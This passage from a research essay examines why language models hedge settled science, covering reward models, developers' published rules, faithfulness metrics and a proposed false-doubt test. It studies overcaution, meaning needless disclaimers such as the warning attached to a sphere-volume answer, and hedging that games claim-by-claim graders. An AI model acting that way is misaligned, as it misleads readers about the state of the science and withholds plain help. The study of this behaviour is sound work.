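Only the first result would support the explanation. With 200 settled claims, a reward model unaffected by the remark would favour the version containing it in about half the pairs, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A preference of 60% would therefore be clearly above chance. The researchers should use many wordings of the remark, since a reward model that scores Farah below Sock might also arbitrarily favour one particular phrase. They should also include "I am not certain that this explanation is right"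 as a third version, to check whether the earlier findings on short answers also hold for explanations.

A positive δ would establish the second step but not the first, because reward models can pick up preferences that raters don't have. Testing the first step would require human raters to compare the same pairs. Recording whether they looked anything up would help, because a rater who knows that the cause of the seasons is settled may penalize the caveat as an error, while one who doesn't may take it for thoroughness. Testing the third step would require training a model on the reward and counting the caveats it adds to settled claims that were not in the training set.

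Raters could judge the same explanations that readers see in the experiment proposed earlier. This would show whether the caveats raters like best are also the ones that mislead readers.

### Other sources of caveats

Even if RLHF does not reward needless caveats, models could have picked up the habit elsewhere, perhaps from academic prose. Hyland found that research articles hedge far more than textbooks, so a model trained on many of them may explain settled science as tentatively as a new finding. This would fit Bakhshi's finding that AI essays often end by leaving the question open, since research articles commonly close with a call for further research. It fits less well with the finding that AI essays had twice as many empty markers of doubt as magazine and blog writing, unless academic texts influence a model's style much more than magazines and blogs do.

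Developers have also asked for some caveats directly. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, called for a "concise disclaimer" on sensitive subjects such as law, medicine and money. In one example, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. OpenAI marked the flat reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. The approved reply names that condition as the typical cause, lists what can bring it on, and advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is frequent or severe. Those caveats are grounded, because one sentence from a user is not enough for a diagnosis.

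Another example is closer to a needless caveat. A user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and shows no sign of wanting to build it. The approved reply gives the formula for a sphere, then adds that explosives can be dangerous and that the explanation is not for use in real life. The warning doesn't cast doubt on the geometry, but the answer was settled and the user could have done without it. However, OpenAI marked a reply to an investor as a violation when it said little more than "I'm not a licensed financial advisor", so the company did not want disclaimers to replace help.

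Rules about medicine could affect explanations of astronomy if models generalise from them. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith give this as a reason to avoid rigid rules. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that did not serve the person, it might come to behave in general as if it cared more about covering itself than about helping. They write that training on narrow behaviour often has such broad effects. They describe this as Anthropic's "present understanding" and give no data for it, but the company has more experience of training models than almost anyone else.

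*Political even-handedness.* Developers want people of all parties to trust their systems, so they train models to present several sides of political questions. Some settled scientific claims are also political issues, and a model could present several sides of those too. Grok seems to do this with climate change, but Cheon found almost no such false balance in three small models. Political even-handedness also can't easily explain a needless caveat about the seasons, which aren't a political issue.

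Developers increasingly train models with automatic graders that check an answer claim by claim. A hedged claim is harder to mark as wrong, as Benton and van Elswyk's argument implies. If a grader gives a hedged claim full credit when it is right and a smaller penalty when it is wrong, hedging raises the expected score for every claim that has any chance of being wrong, including nearly all settled ones.

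The researchers behind *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, took this risk seriously enough to guard against it. They allow each caption a number of uncertain phrases that depends on its length, and multiply the reward by

e^(−0.1 × number of phrases above the allowance).

One extra hedge therefore reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%. The allowance is meant to exempt occasional, natural uncertainty so that only systematic hedging is penalized. But the penalty depends only on how many hedging phrases appear, not on whether each is justified, so a caption with one empty hedge would lose nothing, while an honest caption of a very blurred photograph could lose a lot.

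A system prompt is the instructions a company gives a model before the conversation starts, usually where the user can't see them. A company that runs a health service might tell the model to be careful with every claim, and the model may then also hedge when it explains the seasons. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* says that Claude should be more cautious about sharing some medical information if the system prompt warns of vulnerable users.

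These sources could all contribute at once, but they would leave different traces:

| Source | Where needless caveats should appear |
|---|---|
| Academic prose | Already in the model before developers train it as an assistant |
| Required disclaimers | Mostly on health, law and money, with some spread to other subjects |
| Political even-handedness | On science that divides political parties |
| Automatic grading | On claims that a grader could mark as wrong, more often after training with such a grader |
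| System prompts | Only while the prompt is in place |
| Rater preferences | On all subjects, more often after RLHF than before |

Researchers can check most of this with open models whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, as Leng and colleagues did for confidence ratings. With commercial systems, outsiders can usually only compare answers across subjects and prompts. For example, if a chatbot added as many empty caveats when explaining the seasons as when explaining vaccines, even-handedness would be an unlikely cause.

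### What developers ask for

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says that it wants needless caveats, and Anthropic says that it does not. The January 2026 version of its constitution lists ways Claude can be too cautious, including giving a response that "adds excessive warnings, disclaimers, or caveats that aren't necessary or useful" and giving a "wishy-washy" answer when caution isn't needed.

The rules on honesty go further. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to express its beliefs with exactly as much confidence as it has. This forbids needless doubt as well as bluster, though the standard is Claude's own confidence, not the state of the science. The rules also forbid creating false impressions through "technically true statements" or "misleading implicature", which is almost exactly the charge against the seasons caveat. A separate rule condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague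 answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. A caveat added out of habit is not deliberate, so the rule on false impressions seems to fit better, although it is also worded in terms of what Claude should never "try" to do.

Under the constitution, Claude should represent several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Read strictly, that rules out false balance on settled science, where an empirical consensus exists. But Claude should also "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions", and the cause of global warming is a political question in some countries as well as a settled scientific one. It is also meant to be factually accurate on such topics, which should decide the matter in favour of the science. A model that has learned the rule about balance better than the exception could still present the science as disputed.

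OpenAI has revised its rules more often. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how models should deal with false or unsupported premises, where *Pushback in a Haystack* found many roundabout corrections. It also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is reorganised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as requiring a model to be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. That supports a caveat such as "I have not checked this figure" when it is true, but not a claim that scientists are uncertain when they are not.

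The October revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, which leaves more to the model's judgement. This may change little in practice, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practical effect.

Published rules are evidence of what a developer wants, but training may produce something else. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. OpenAI has said that its current models do not fully reflect the October version and that it is exploring new training methods to change this, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. If a reward model gives even a slight bonus for mentioning continuing debate, the bonus will encourage the needless caveats that a written rule discourages. Both companies could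 check for such a bonus by running the paired comparison on their own reward models, and they could publish the average δ without releasing the models.

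## Checking caveats against the model's own uncertainty

Anthropic's rule that Claude should sound exactly as confident as it is resembles a standard that researchers use to test models, in which a hedge is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, whether or not the model is right. A model should sound unsure if its answer changes each time someone repeats a question, but should not hedge if its answer is always the same. Researchers can run this check on thousands of answers because it doesn't require a list of settled claims or a panel of experts. It exposes some needless hedges, but in its current form it misses the caveat about scientists debating.

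### From repeated answers to a score

Most later studies follow a method that Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* It has five steps:

1. Divide an answer into separate claims.
2. Put the same question to the model another 20 times. The model picks its words partly at random, so the new answers can differ.
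3. For each claim, take the share of new answers that agree with it as the model's confidence.
4. Rate how decisive the wording of each claim sounds, from 0 to 1.
5. Compare the two numbers.

A second language model, the judge, does the dividing, comparing and rating.

One way to define agreement is to group the answers by meaning and take the share in the largest group. Yona and colleagues count contradictions instead. Suppose a model says half the time that Barack Obama was born in "Honolulu, Hawaii" and half the time that he was born in "Hawaii". A strict grouping by meaning separates these answers and gives a confidence of 0.5. But the answers don't contradict each other, so counting contradictions gives a confidence of 1.

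For an answer with n claims, where d is the decisiveness of a claim and c the model's confidence in it,

faithfulness = 1 − (|d₁ − c₁| + … + |dₙ − cₙ|) / n.

Here is an invented example with three claims:

| Claim | Decisiveness | New answers that agree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons." | 1.00 | 20 of 20 | 0.00 |
| "The axis probably leans 23.4°." | 0.70 | 19 of 20 | 0.25 |
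| "In 2026 the Earth was nearest to the Sun on 3 January." | 1.00 | 12 of 20 | 0.40 |

The average gap is 0.22, so the answer scores 0.78. It loses points for an unnecessary "probably" on the second claim and for a missing hedge on the third, even though the date is correct. If the first sentence said that the tilt "may" cause the seasons, with a decisiveness of 0.5, the score would fall to 0.62. The method therefore penalizes a needless hedge on the main claim, provided the model's confidence in that claim is high.

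Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of confidence. At a true confidence of 0.6, the standard error is 0.11. A model that contradicts a claim 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of giving 20 answers with no contradiction.

### A flaw in the averaged score

A model's average faithfulness across many answers depends heavily on how confident the model usually is, which makes it a poor way to compare models. A model that is nearly always confident and never hedges scores high even though it never adjusts its wording. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results to get the conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG).

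A model that states everything plainly scores about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its faithfulness therefore equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bins. Yona and colleagues use 0.5 as the baseline for wording that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, but such wording can score higher. A model that writes "possibly" on every claim, with a decisiveness of 0.5, scores about 0.75 because its decisiveness differs from its confidence by only 0.25 on average.

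This matters a lot for settled science. Suppose a model answers 1,000 elementary questions, 910 of them with full confidence, and the other 90 answers fall in the nine lower confidence bins, 10 in each.

| Wording | Simple average | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Everything stated plainly | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| "Possibly" on everything | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The second model needlessly hedges 910 answers but gets the better cMFG. Anyone using the method to look for needless caveats should report the top confidence bin separately, because the model has no uncertainty to express about those claims.

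### How decisive a hedge sounds

The score also depends on how well the judge rates the wording. Yona and colleagues define decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on the answer's wording. They compared their judge's ratings with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely" and found general agreement.

Later checks were less favourable. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) compared scores for 300 hedged answers with human ratings of the same hedges. The original scoring setup correlated with the human ratings at only 0.21, while a revised prompt with a different judge reached 0.67. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) point out that the survey covered just 18 phrases. They collected 50,000 human ratings of 10,000 hedged answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5's typical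 error was about 17 points when it followed the original scoring instructions, compared with about 7 for a small model they trained on human ratings.

An error of 17 points is nearly as large as the average gap in the example above. The 7-point figure is probably too optimistic because Tao and colleagues dropped ratings far from the average for their level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and they tested only on the 1,622 answers that still had at least three. The filter removes careless ratings, but also ratings from careful people who understood a phrase differently.

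*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps readers' disagreement in the data by representing a hedged statement as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities that different readers might take from it. The curve's mean, α / (α + β), is the average reading, and the sum α + β is larger when readers agree more closely. If half the readers take a phrase to mean 20% and half take it to mean 80%, the mean is 50%, just as it is for a phrase that everyone reads as 50%. A single score would treat the two phrases as equal, although the first misinforms nearly everyone. The paper used three small language models in place of human readers.

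Terranova and colleagues fitted such curves to about 5,000 human judgements of 560 hedged answers in seven languages. Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to the weakest hedges than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to the strongest expressions. On average, Italian raters placed the answers between 47% and 69%, and Japanese raters between 34% and 60%. But GPT-5 mini wrote the answers, and its weak hedges in Italian may not have been as weak as those in Japanese, so part of the difference could come from the phrases rather than the readers.

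The meanings of hedging phrases also differ between fields. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, by Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), uses "very likely" for a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, whereas the IPCC uses it for a probability of at least 90%. A judge using the paper's scale would rate an answer that quotes the IPCC correctly as less decisive than it is.

### Prompting models to hedge faithfully

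Yona and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, and on Natural Questions, which contains questions from real users. Without instructions to hedge, the models never did, even when they would often have given a different answer if asked again, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models often hedged answers they were confident in and stated doubtful ones plainly, so asking for hedges can produce needless ones as well as useful ones.

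Liu and colleagues repeated the test with 16 models and ten sets of questions, including science exams. They then tried to improve the results with what they call metacognitive prompts, in which they told a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. The most effective prompts also included examples of hedging language. Across models and question sets, the prompts raised the average cMFG by up to 0.30 over no instruction. People preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers produced by a simple request for hedging.

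The table shows the range of scores across models. The last row is for a training method that the next part describes.

| Method | Models and questions | cMFG with no instruction | cMFG with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple prompt for each model and question set | 16 models, ten sets | 0.36–0.54 | 0.50–0.62 |
| Metacognitive prompts with examples of hedges | Four models, PopQA | 0.50–0.55 | 0.63–0.75 |
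| Training on faithful hedges | Three models, PopQA | 0.52–0.53 | 0.71–0.79 |

A model that wrote "possibly" every time would do about as well as the best metacognitive prompts, which look very effective only when compared with a baseline of 0.5. People's preference for the prompted answers suggests that the prompts do more than make the model hedge every answer equally, although people may also like answers that just sound more careful.

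Liu and colleagues also show that faithfulness differs from calibration, the match between confidence and correctness. Two methods designed to improve calibration cut the cMFG of four models to between 0.10 and 0.29. Yona and colleagues describe a case where the two goals can conflict. A model trained on conspiracy forums might be confident in a falsehood. A faithful answer would assert the falsehood, while a calibrated answer would hedge it heavily and so misrepresent the model's confidence.

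*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the current best models at 0.5 to 0.7, so newer models alone have not solved the problem.

### Training on faithful hedges

Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge according to their own uncertainty. They asked three open models 5,654 questions from PopQA, ten times each, and measured how often the answers contradicted one another. They then added a hedge to each answer that matched the model's confidence in it, from "impossible" below 0.1 to "certain" above 0.9, and trained the models on the hedged answers. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it changes how a model expresses its beliefs and is meant to leave the beliefs unchanged.

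The training worked best when another model had worked the hedges into the sentences. cMFG then rose to 0.71 for Tülu3 8B, 0.79 for OLMo2 7B and 0.78 for OLMo2 13B. The largest model kept most of its gain on two other sets of questions but lost a little accuracy. On Natural Questions, for example, its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 41.4%.

These scores are only slightly higher than a model would get by attaching "possibly" to every answer, but the trained model clearly varied its hedges. It called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of the PopQA questions, which were so hard that it got only 22% right. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The hedge is faithful, but the answer is strange because, by the argument from relevance, a reader may wonder why anyone would have thought of Elsley. Answering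 "I don't know" would be more helpful.

Training can also introduce needless hedges. After training, 94 of 932 test answers were less faithful than the original model's. The largest drops in faithfulness came on questions where the model was confident but the new wording was too weak. This kind of error would matter more on elementary science, where a model should almost always be confident, than it does on PopQA.

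*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal by rewarding models during training.

### Do hedges have a stable meaning for the model?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. Someone who knew the model's habits could then work out what its hedges meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences containing it. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its value is 0.8.

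These values predicted a model's confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16. On a different set, the average errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Different hedges had similar values, with a standard deviation between 8% and 29% of their average. If the average was 0.8, for example, most hedges would have values within about 0.06 to 0.23 of it.

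Whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-32B hedge at all is some indication of their confidence, but their choice between "probably" and "I think" is a much weaker one. Liu and Cohan compared how each model ranked its hedges on different sets of questions. When they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the hedges, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.86 for Gemini and 0.88 for Qwen. Without it, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27.

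Metacognitive prompts made the hedges even harder to tell apart, as the values moved closer together in all four models that Liu and Cohan tested with such a prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, their relative spread fell from 29% to 13%. We would expect this if part of the gain in cMFG came from more uniform hedging, but it doesn't prove that it did.

Part of the difficulty seems to be choosing the right words, even when a model has the right number. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to describe each one with a term from a fixed list. The likelihood terms were the seven used by the IPCC. The models usually chose the same term when shown the same prediction again, but they did not reliably use stronger terms for higher probabilities. They did even worse at describing how precise a prediction was. Supplying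 the exact probability and precision did not solve the problem. Six of the nine models had no more than eight billion parameters, so the results may understate how well the largest systems do.

### Letting another program choose the words

Yeh and colleagues' method chooses the hedges instead of leaving that choice to the model. It collects 20 of the model's answers to a question, groups them by meaning and keeps one from the largest group. If that group contains 15 answers, the method represents the model's confidence as a Beta distribution with α = 15 and β = 5, which has a mean of 0.75. It then adjusts the mean using questions with known answers, looks up hedges that readers take to express a similar level of confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them.

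Yeh and colleagues tested their method on five open models and three sets of questions. It reduced unfaithfulness, as they measure it, by up to 66% and calibration error by up to 58%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, unfaithfulness fell by only about 22% when the confidence came from grouped answers. They also define faithfulness differently, by how surprised a reader would be to learn whether the answer was right. An honest report of a mistaken belief therefore counts as unfaithful, so their result can't be compared with a cMFG.

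Checking caveats against correctness may be more useful to readers. A student wants to know how likely an explanation is to be right, and the model's confidence helps only if it predicts that. Terranova and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 23 versions of open models and found that the models' internal probabilities were the best guide to correctness, followed by agreement among ten repeated answers. When the models wrote free answers, hedges matched correctness slightly better than internal probabilities did, but the average errors were very large for both, at 0.49 for hedges and 0.54 for internal probabilities. The models were generally better calibrated in English than in the other languages, although the difference from French was not significant.

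### A model that is unsure of a settled fact

Suppose a small model names the tilt of the Earth's axis as the cause of the seasons in 12 of 20 answers and blames the distance to the Sun in the other eight. Its confidence in the tilt is 0.6, and a faithful answer should sound about that sure. The model could write either of these sentences:

- I think the tilt causes the seasons, but I'm not certain.
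- The tilt is thought to cause the seasons, but scientists are not certain.

The score measures only how much doubt a sentence expresses, not whose doubt it is, so if both sentences express 60% confidence, both get a perfect score. The first sentence gives the student a good reason to check another source. The second is false, and a student who believes it has no reason to check, because other sources would presumably be unsure too.

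Current training methods may even encourage the confusion. Eikema and colleagues trained their models on phrases such as "It is likely" and "It is somewhat doubtful", which leave out who is uncertain. In an explanation of science, readers may well assume it is the scientists. This should be easy to fix. When Eikema and colleagues used a different set of phrases, cMFG only changed from 0.78 to 0.80, so phrases such as "I am fairly sure" would probably work too. A judge could also record whose uncertainty an answer describes, and reject any answer that attributes the model's uncertainty to a field.

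Yona and colleagues distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from ambiguity in the question, and note that the two call for different wording. Asking the model the same question repeatedly isn't enough to tell them apart. If someone asks when summer begins, a model may say 1 June in half its answers and 21 June in the rest, because meteorologists and astronomers use different definitions. "I'm not sure" would match the variation but wrongly suggest that the model lacks knowledge. A grounded caveat would mention the two definitions.

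The opposite mismatch is also possible. A model might put climate sensitivity at 3°C in all 20 answers. Stating this figure without its range would match the model's own uncertainty but hide real uncertainty in the science.

### A caveat that the model always repeats

The clause "though scientists may still be debating other causes" is harder to catch because it can count as a separate claim. If a model habitually ends its explanations this way and does so in all 20 answers, no answer contradicts the clause, so the model's confidence in it is 1. The score is then lowered only by the word "may", which makes the clause sound less certain than the model is. The most faithful revision would be "scientists are still debating other causes", which is worse because it presents speculation as fact.

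If only one answer contains the clause, the result depends on how the judge treats answers that omit it. The other 19 explain the tilt without mentioning a debate. They don't contradict the clause, so its confidence is still 1 under the rule of Yona and colleagues. Liu and colleagues instead look at whether the other answers support each claim, so the clause would probably get a confidence near zero and the check would flag it. Requiring support is therefore the better rule for caveats, but it catches only those the model adds occasionally and misses the habitual ones, which reach the most readers.

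Researchers have found the same weakness with wrong answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats every time it answers the same question. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, and all four detection methods in the study clearly struggled to detect them. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) raises the same concern about models that reason before they answer.

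*Too Consistent to Detect* found that using a second model helped detect repeated errors, and this might help with caveats too. If one system always mentions a debate about the seasons and another never does, it's worth checking whether the debate exists. But systems from different developers learn from much of the same text and may have picked up the same closing remark. If so, their agreement would be no better evidence of a real debate than 20 answers from one system.

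## Checking caveats against the evidence and the reader

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't establish whether astronomers are debating other causes of the seasons. Someone has to check the research. Even then, a caveat that the research supports can leave readers worse informed, and readers can overlook one that it doesn't support. A full test therefore also has to compare the caveat with the evidence, and compare what readers believe after reading the explanation with and without the caveat. Researchers have built tools that do parts of this, mostly for other purposes.

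### Counting hedges

The simplest tool for checking caveats is a list of hedging words. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for patterns in a model's behaviour. One of its tasks concerns hedging on contested and settled topics, though the published instructions are only for finding missing hedges. A search model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposes a kind of contested question that gpt-4o-mini may answer without hedging, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation or what caused the Bronze Age collapse. It then writes questions of that kind, and a program checks each answer for hedging words. A pattern counts as a discovery if there is strong evidence that more than 33% of such answers contain no hedging words.

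Anyone who tests enough patterns will find some by chance, so the method keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. Madras and colleagues also tried to reproduce each discovery with 100 new questions. A run of 600 questions found about 12 patterns on average, and they reproduced nearly all of them. When they instead asked gpt-4o-mini to describe its own behaviour, the search model drew an average of 7.5 hypotheses per run from its replies, and on average they reproduced fewer than one. Asking a system where it hedges too little is evidently less reliable than counting, and the same is probably true of asking where it hedges too much.

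The result shows that this older model often states contested claims flatly, but it doesn't give an overall rate, because the search deliberately looks for the worst topics. Checking for hedges with a word list also doesn't show which claim a hedge applies to. If "may" is on the list, an answer would pass even if it flatly stated that seed oils cause inflammation and used "may" only to add that the reader "may" prefer olive oil.

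Tests of political neutrality use a language model as the judge instead. One common scale runs from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a heavily hedged one. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, uses it to test how stable AI judges are, and *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) reprints it. Any caveat, statement of uncertainty or opposing view raises the score, whether or not the evidence supports it. That is reasonable for questions such as how many immigrants a country should admit, where the aim is to check whether a model treats both sides alike. But an answer about the seasons that mentions the small effect of Earth's distance from the sun could score the same as one that invents a debate.

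*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) comes a little closer to judging the caveat itself. Its 0-to-4 scale rates how far a speaker's hedges show openness to other views, and it gives no credit for "empty filler with no real limit on certainty". But the judge doesn't have to decide whether the limit is justified. "Scientists may still be debating other causes" would probably earn credit because it does limit certainty.

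### Comparing a caveat with its source

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, checked whether caveats in AI-revised paragraphs had support in the originals. They gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. Another model compared every sentence of each revision with the original paragraph. It separated limitations that the original mentions from three kinds of unsupported qualification: statements that the results do not show something, doubts that the original does not raise, and vague restrictions to "the evaluated settings".

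In paragraphs that analyse results, the authors' own text had 0.04 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions and 1.30 in GPT-6-astra's. Whether models add these qualifications depends heavily on the request. None of the 12 models added them when the researchers asked only for polishing, but they appeared both when the researchers asked for scientific accuracy and when they mentioned reviewers.

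Two doctoral students then read the full papers and judged 60 of the added qualifications. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong, and they disagreed on the other 5. More than a quarter of the qualifications therefore had support in the paper, even though the paragraph gave none. A rater can't call a caveat empty just because the surrounding text gives no reason for it.

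One shortcut for this check is to have a model judge the authors' claims from a summary of each paper's methods and results. This failed when Liao and colleagues tried it. Two other students agreed with the model on 9 of 12 claims it had labelled supported, but on none of the 12 it had labelled overstated. A checker with that fault would raise doubts that people who know the papers would not accept.

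*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) points to a similar weakness. The researchers showed models up to 16 results from published biology experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. Half of the hypotheses were true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol rated the true one higher about 74% of the time and Claude Opus 5 about 75%. But both models' probabilities were generally too low, and their average squared error was no better than if they had always answered 50%.

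These models can rank hypotheses, but the probabilities they state are a poor guide to how likely each one is. They also changed their estimates by more than individual results justified. Judged against an expert ranking, they gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work in the same way, so they may misjudge whether evidence bears on a claim. The hypotheses were narrow and the evidence for each was limited, so they are very different from claims with decades of research behind them. Still, the results are a reason to have people check the grounds for at least a sample of caveats.

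### Scoring a text by its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, judge a text by what readers believe after reading it. A reader reads a paragraph and later assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question on the same topic. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts are well calibrated. The same paragraph could therefore lead to well-calibrated forecasts from doctors but not from patients.

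To train Llama 2 7B towards this goal, the researchers first had it write many paragraphs on each topic. Another model summarised them, with a confidence for each claim that reflected how many of the paragraphs made it, and Llama learned to write like the summaries. Reinforcement learning followed, with a simulated reader. Apart from technical corrections, the reward was

reward = log(probability that the reader gives to the right answer).

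This is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. Suppose a simulated reader sees an explanation of the seasons and gives a probability of 0.92 that the tilt is the cause, but only 0.74 if the explanation contains the clause about debating scientists. The clause lowers the reward from −0.08 to −0.30. A model trained this way should learn to leave the clause out, as long as the simulated reader reacts to it as people do and some of the questions ask about the cause of the seasons.

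Readers of the trained model's text made better calibrated forecasts than readers of text from a version trained only for factual accuracy, and their answers were right at least as often. Human readers showed this improvement on trivia questions, and simulated readers showed it on science and biomedical questions too.

The method needs questions with known answers, so it can't score a caveat on a claim that is still unresolved. Band and colleagues also told readers to ignore anything they knew about the answer, so the results apply better to people who depend entirely on the model than to those who remember the explanation from school. Hints of disagreement most distort readers' beliefs about what experts think, but none of the questions tested those beliefs.

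In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme object that it is often unclear how readers should interpret hedges. Their method replaces hedges with less specific claims. A model that is unsure whether Los Angeles is the largest American city would say that the largest city is on the coast, instead of "possibly Los Angeles" or "I don't know". The method samples many answers, groups them by meaning, and writes a claim broad enough to cover several groups. It uses questions with known answers to decide how broad the claims must be to reach a chosen accuracy rate.

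Replacing a hedge with a less precise statement works well for details. A model that is unsure of Earth's exact tilt can write "about 23°" instead of "probably 23.4°", and the reader has no hedge to interpret. This doesn't help with the main claim, because a vaguer sentence such as "the seasons have an astronomical cause" would be true but teach a student almost nothing.

### A proposed procedure

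No published test seems to combine these parts for explanations of science. The following procedure is a proposal:

1. Experts rate a list of precisely worded claims. The test keeps the claims that nearly all of them call settled and those that nearly all of them call open.
2. The system answers ordinary questions about each claim, with no instructions on hedging.
3. Raters mark every caveat, and write down what it casts doubt on and what ground it gives.
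4. They check that ground against the research, the scope of the claim or what is known about the system.
5. The researchers compute the false-doubt rate and the missed-doubt rate.

The false-doubt rate is the share of settled claims that the system qualifies with a caveat suggesting scientific doubt. The missed-doubt rate is the share of open claims that it states without a caveat.

It would be wise to word each question in several ways. Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models for neutral passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages and measured where each passage fell between the case for and the case against. Differences among passages by the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, made up 88% of the variation, and most of those differences came from the wording of the prompt. The language of the prompt mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, so a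 rate measured in English may not apply in other languages.

For an explanation of the seasons, the third and fourth steps might look like this:

| Caveat | What it casts doubt on | Ground it gives | Result of the check | False doubt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scientists may still be debating other causes." | The cause of the seasons | None | No such debate | Yes |
| "A recent study questions the role of the tilt." | The cause of the seasons | A study | The study does not exist | Yes |
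| "The distance to the Sun also varies, but this has only a small effect." | Nothing | The size of the effect | Correct | No |
| "I have not checked this figure." | The figure of 23.4° | The system's own checking | The system looked nothing up | No |

A count of hedging words would probably flag only the sentence with "may" in it. The sentence about a study is more misleading, but it contains no obvious hedge.

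### Two invented systems

Suppose researchers test two systems on 200 settled and 200 open claims, with one answer per claim. System A includes caveats that suggest scientific doubt in its answers on 30 settled claims and 150 open ones. System B includes them on 120 settled claims and 170 open ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False-doubt rate | 30/200 = 15% | 120/200 = 60% |
| Missed-doubt rate | 50/200 = 25% | 30/200 = 15% |
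| Share of caveats that fall on open claims | 150/180 = 83% | 170/290 = 59% |

With 200 claims of each kind, the margins of error are fairly small. The 95% interval for the false-doubt rate is about 10 to 20% for System A and 53 to 67% for System B.

System B misses fewer open claims than System A, but only by adding caveats to most of the settled ones. It flags 20 more open claims and casts doubt on 90 more settled ones, so it is better only if missing a real doubt is more than 4.5 times as harmful as raising a false one. That could be true of advice on drug safety, but is unlikely in elementary astronomy.

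The right choice also depends on what people ask about. If 80% of their questions concern settled claims, System B would raise 360 extra false doubts per 1,000 questions and give the same 20 extra warnings, so a missed doubt would have to be 18 times as harmful as a false one to justify choosing B. The shares in the last row of the table would fall to 56% for A and 26% for B. The two rates would stay the same, so they are the better figures to publish.

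Neither rate means much alone. A system that never adds a caveat has a false-doubt rate of 0%, and one that always adds a caveat has a missed-doubt rate of 0%. One can combine them as

score = 1 − false-doubt rate − missed-doubt rate.

A system that adds caveats regardless of whether a claim is settled scores zero on average, no matter how many it adds, and a perfect system scores 1. System A scores 0.60 and System B scores 0.25. By contrast, a model that writes "possibly" on every claim gets an averaged faithfulness score of about 0.75.

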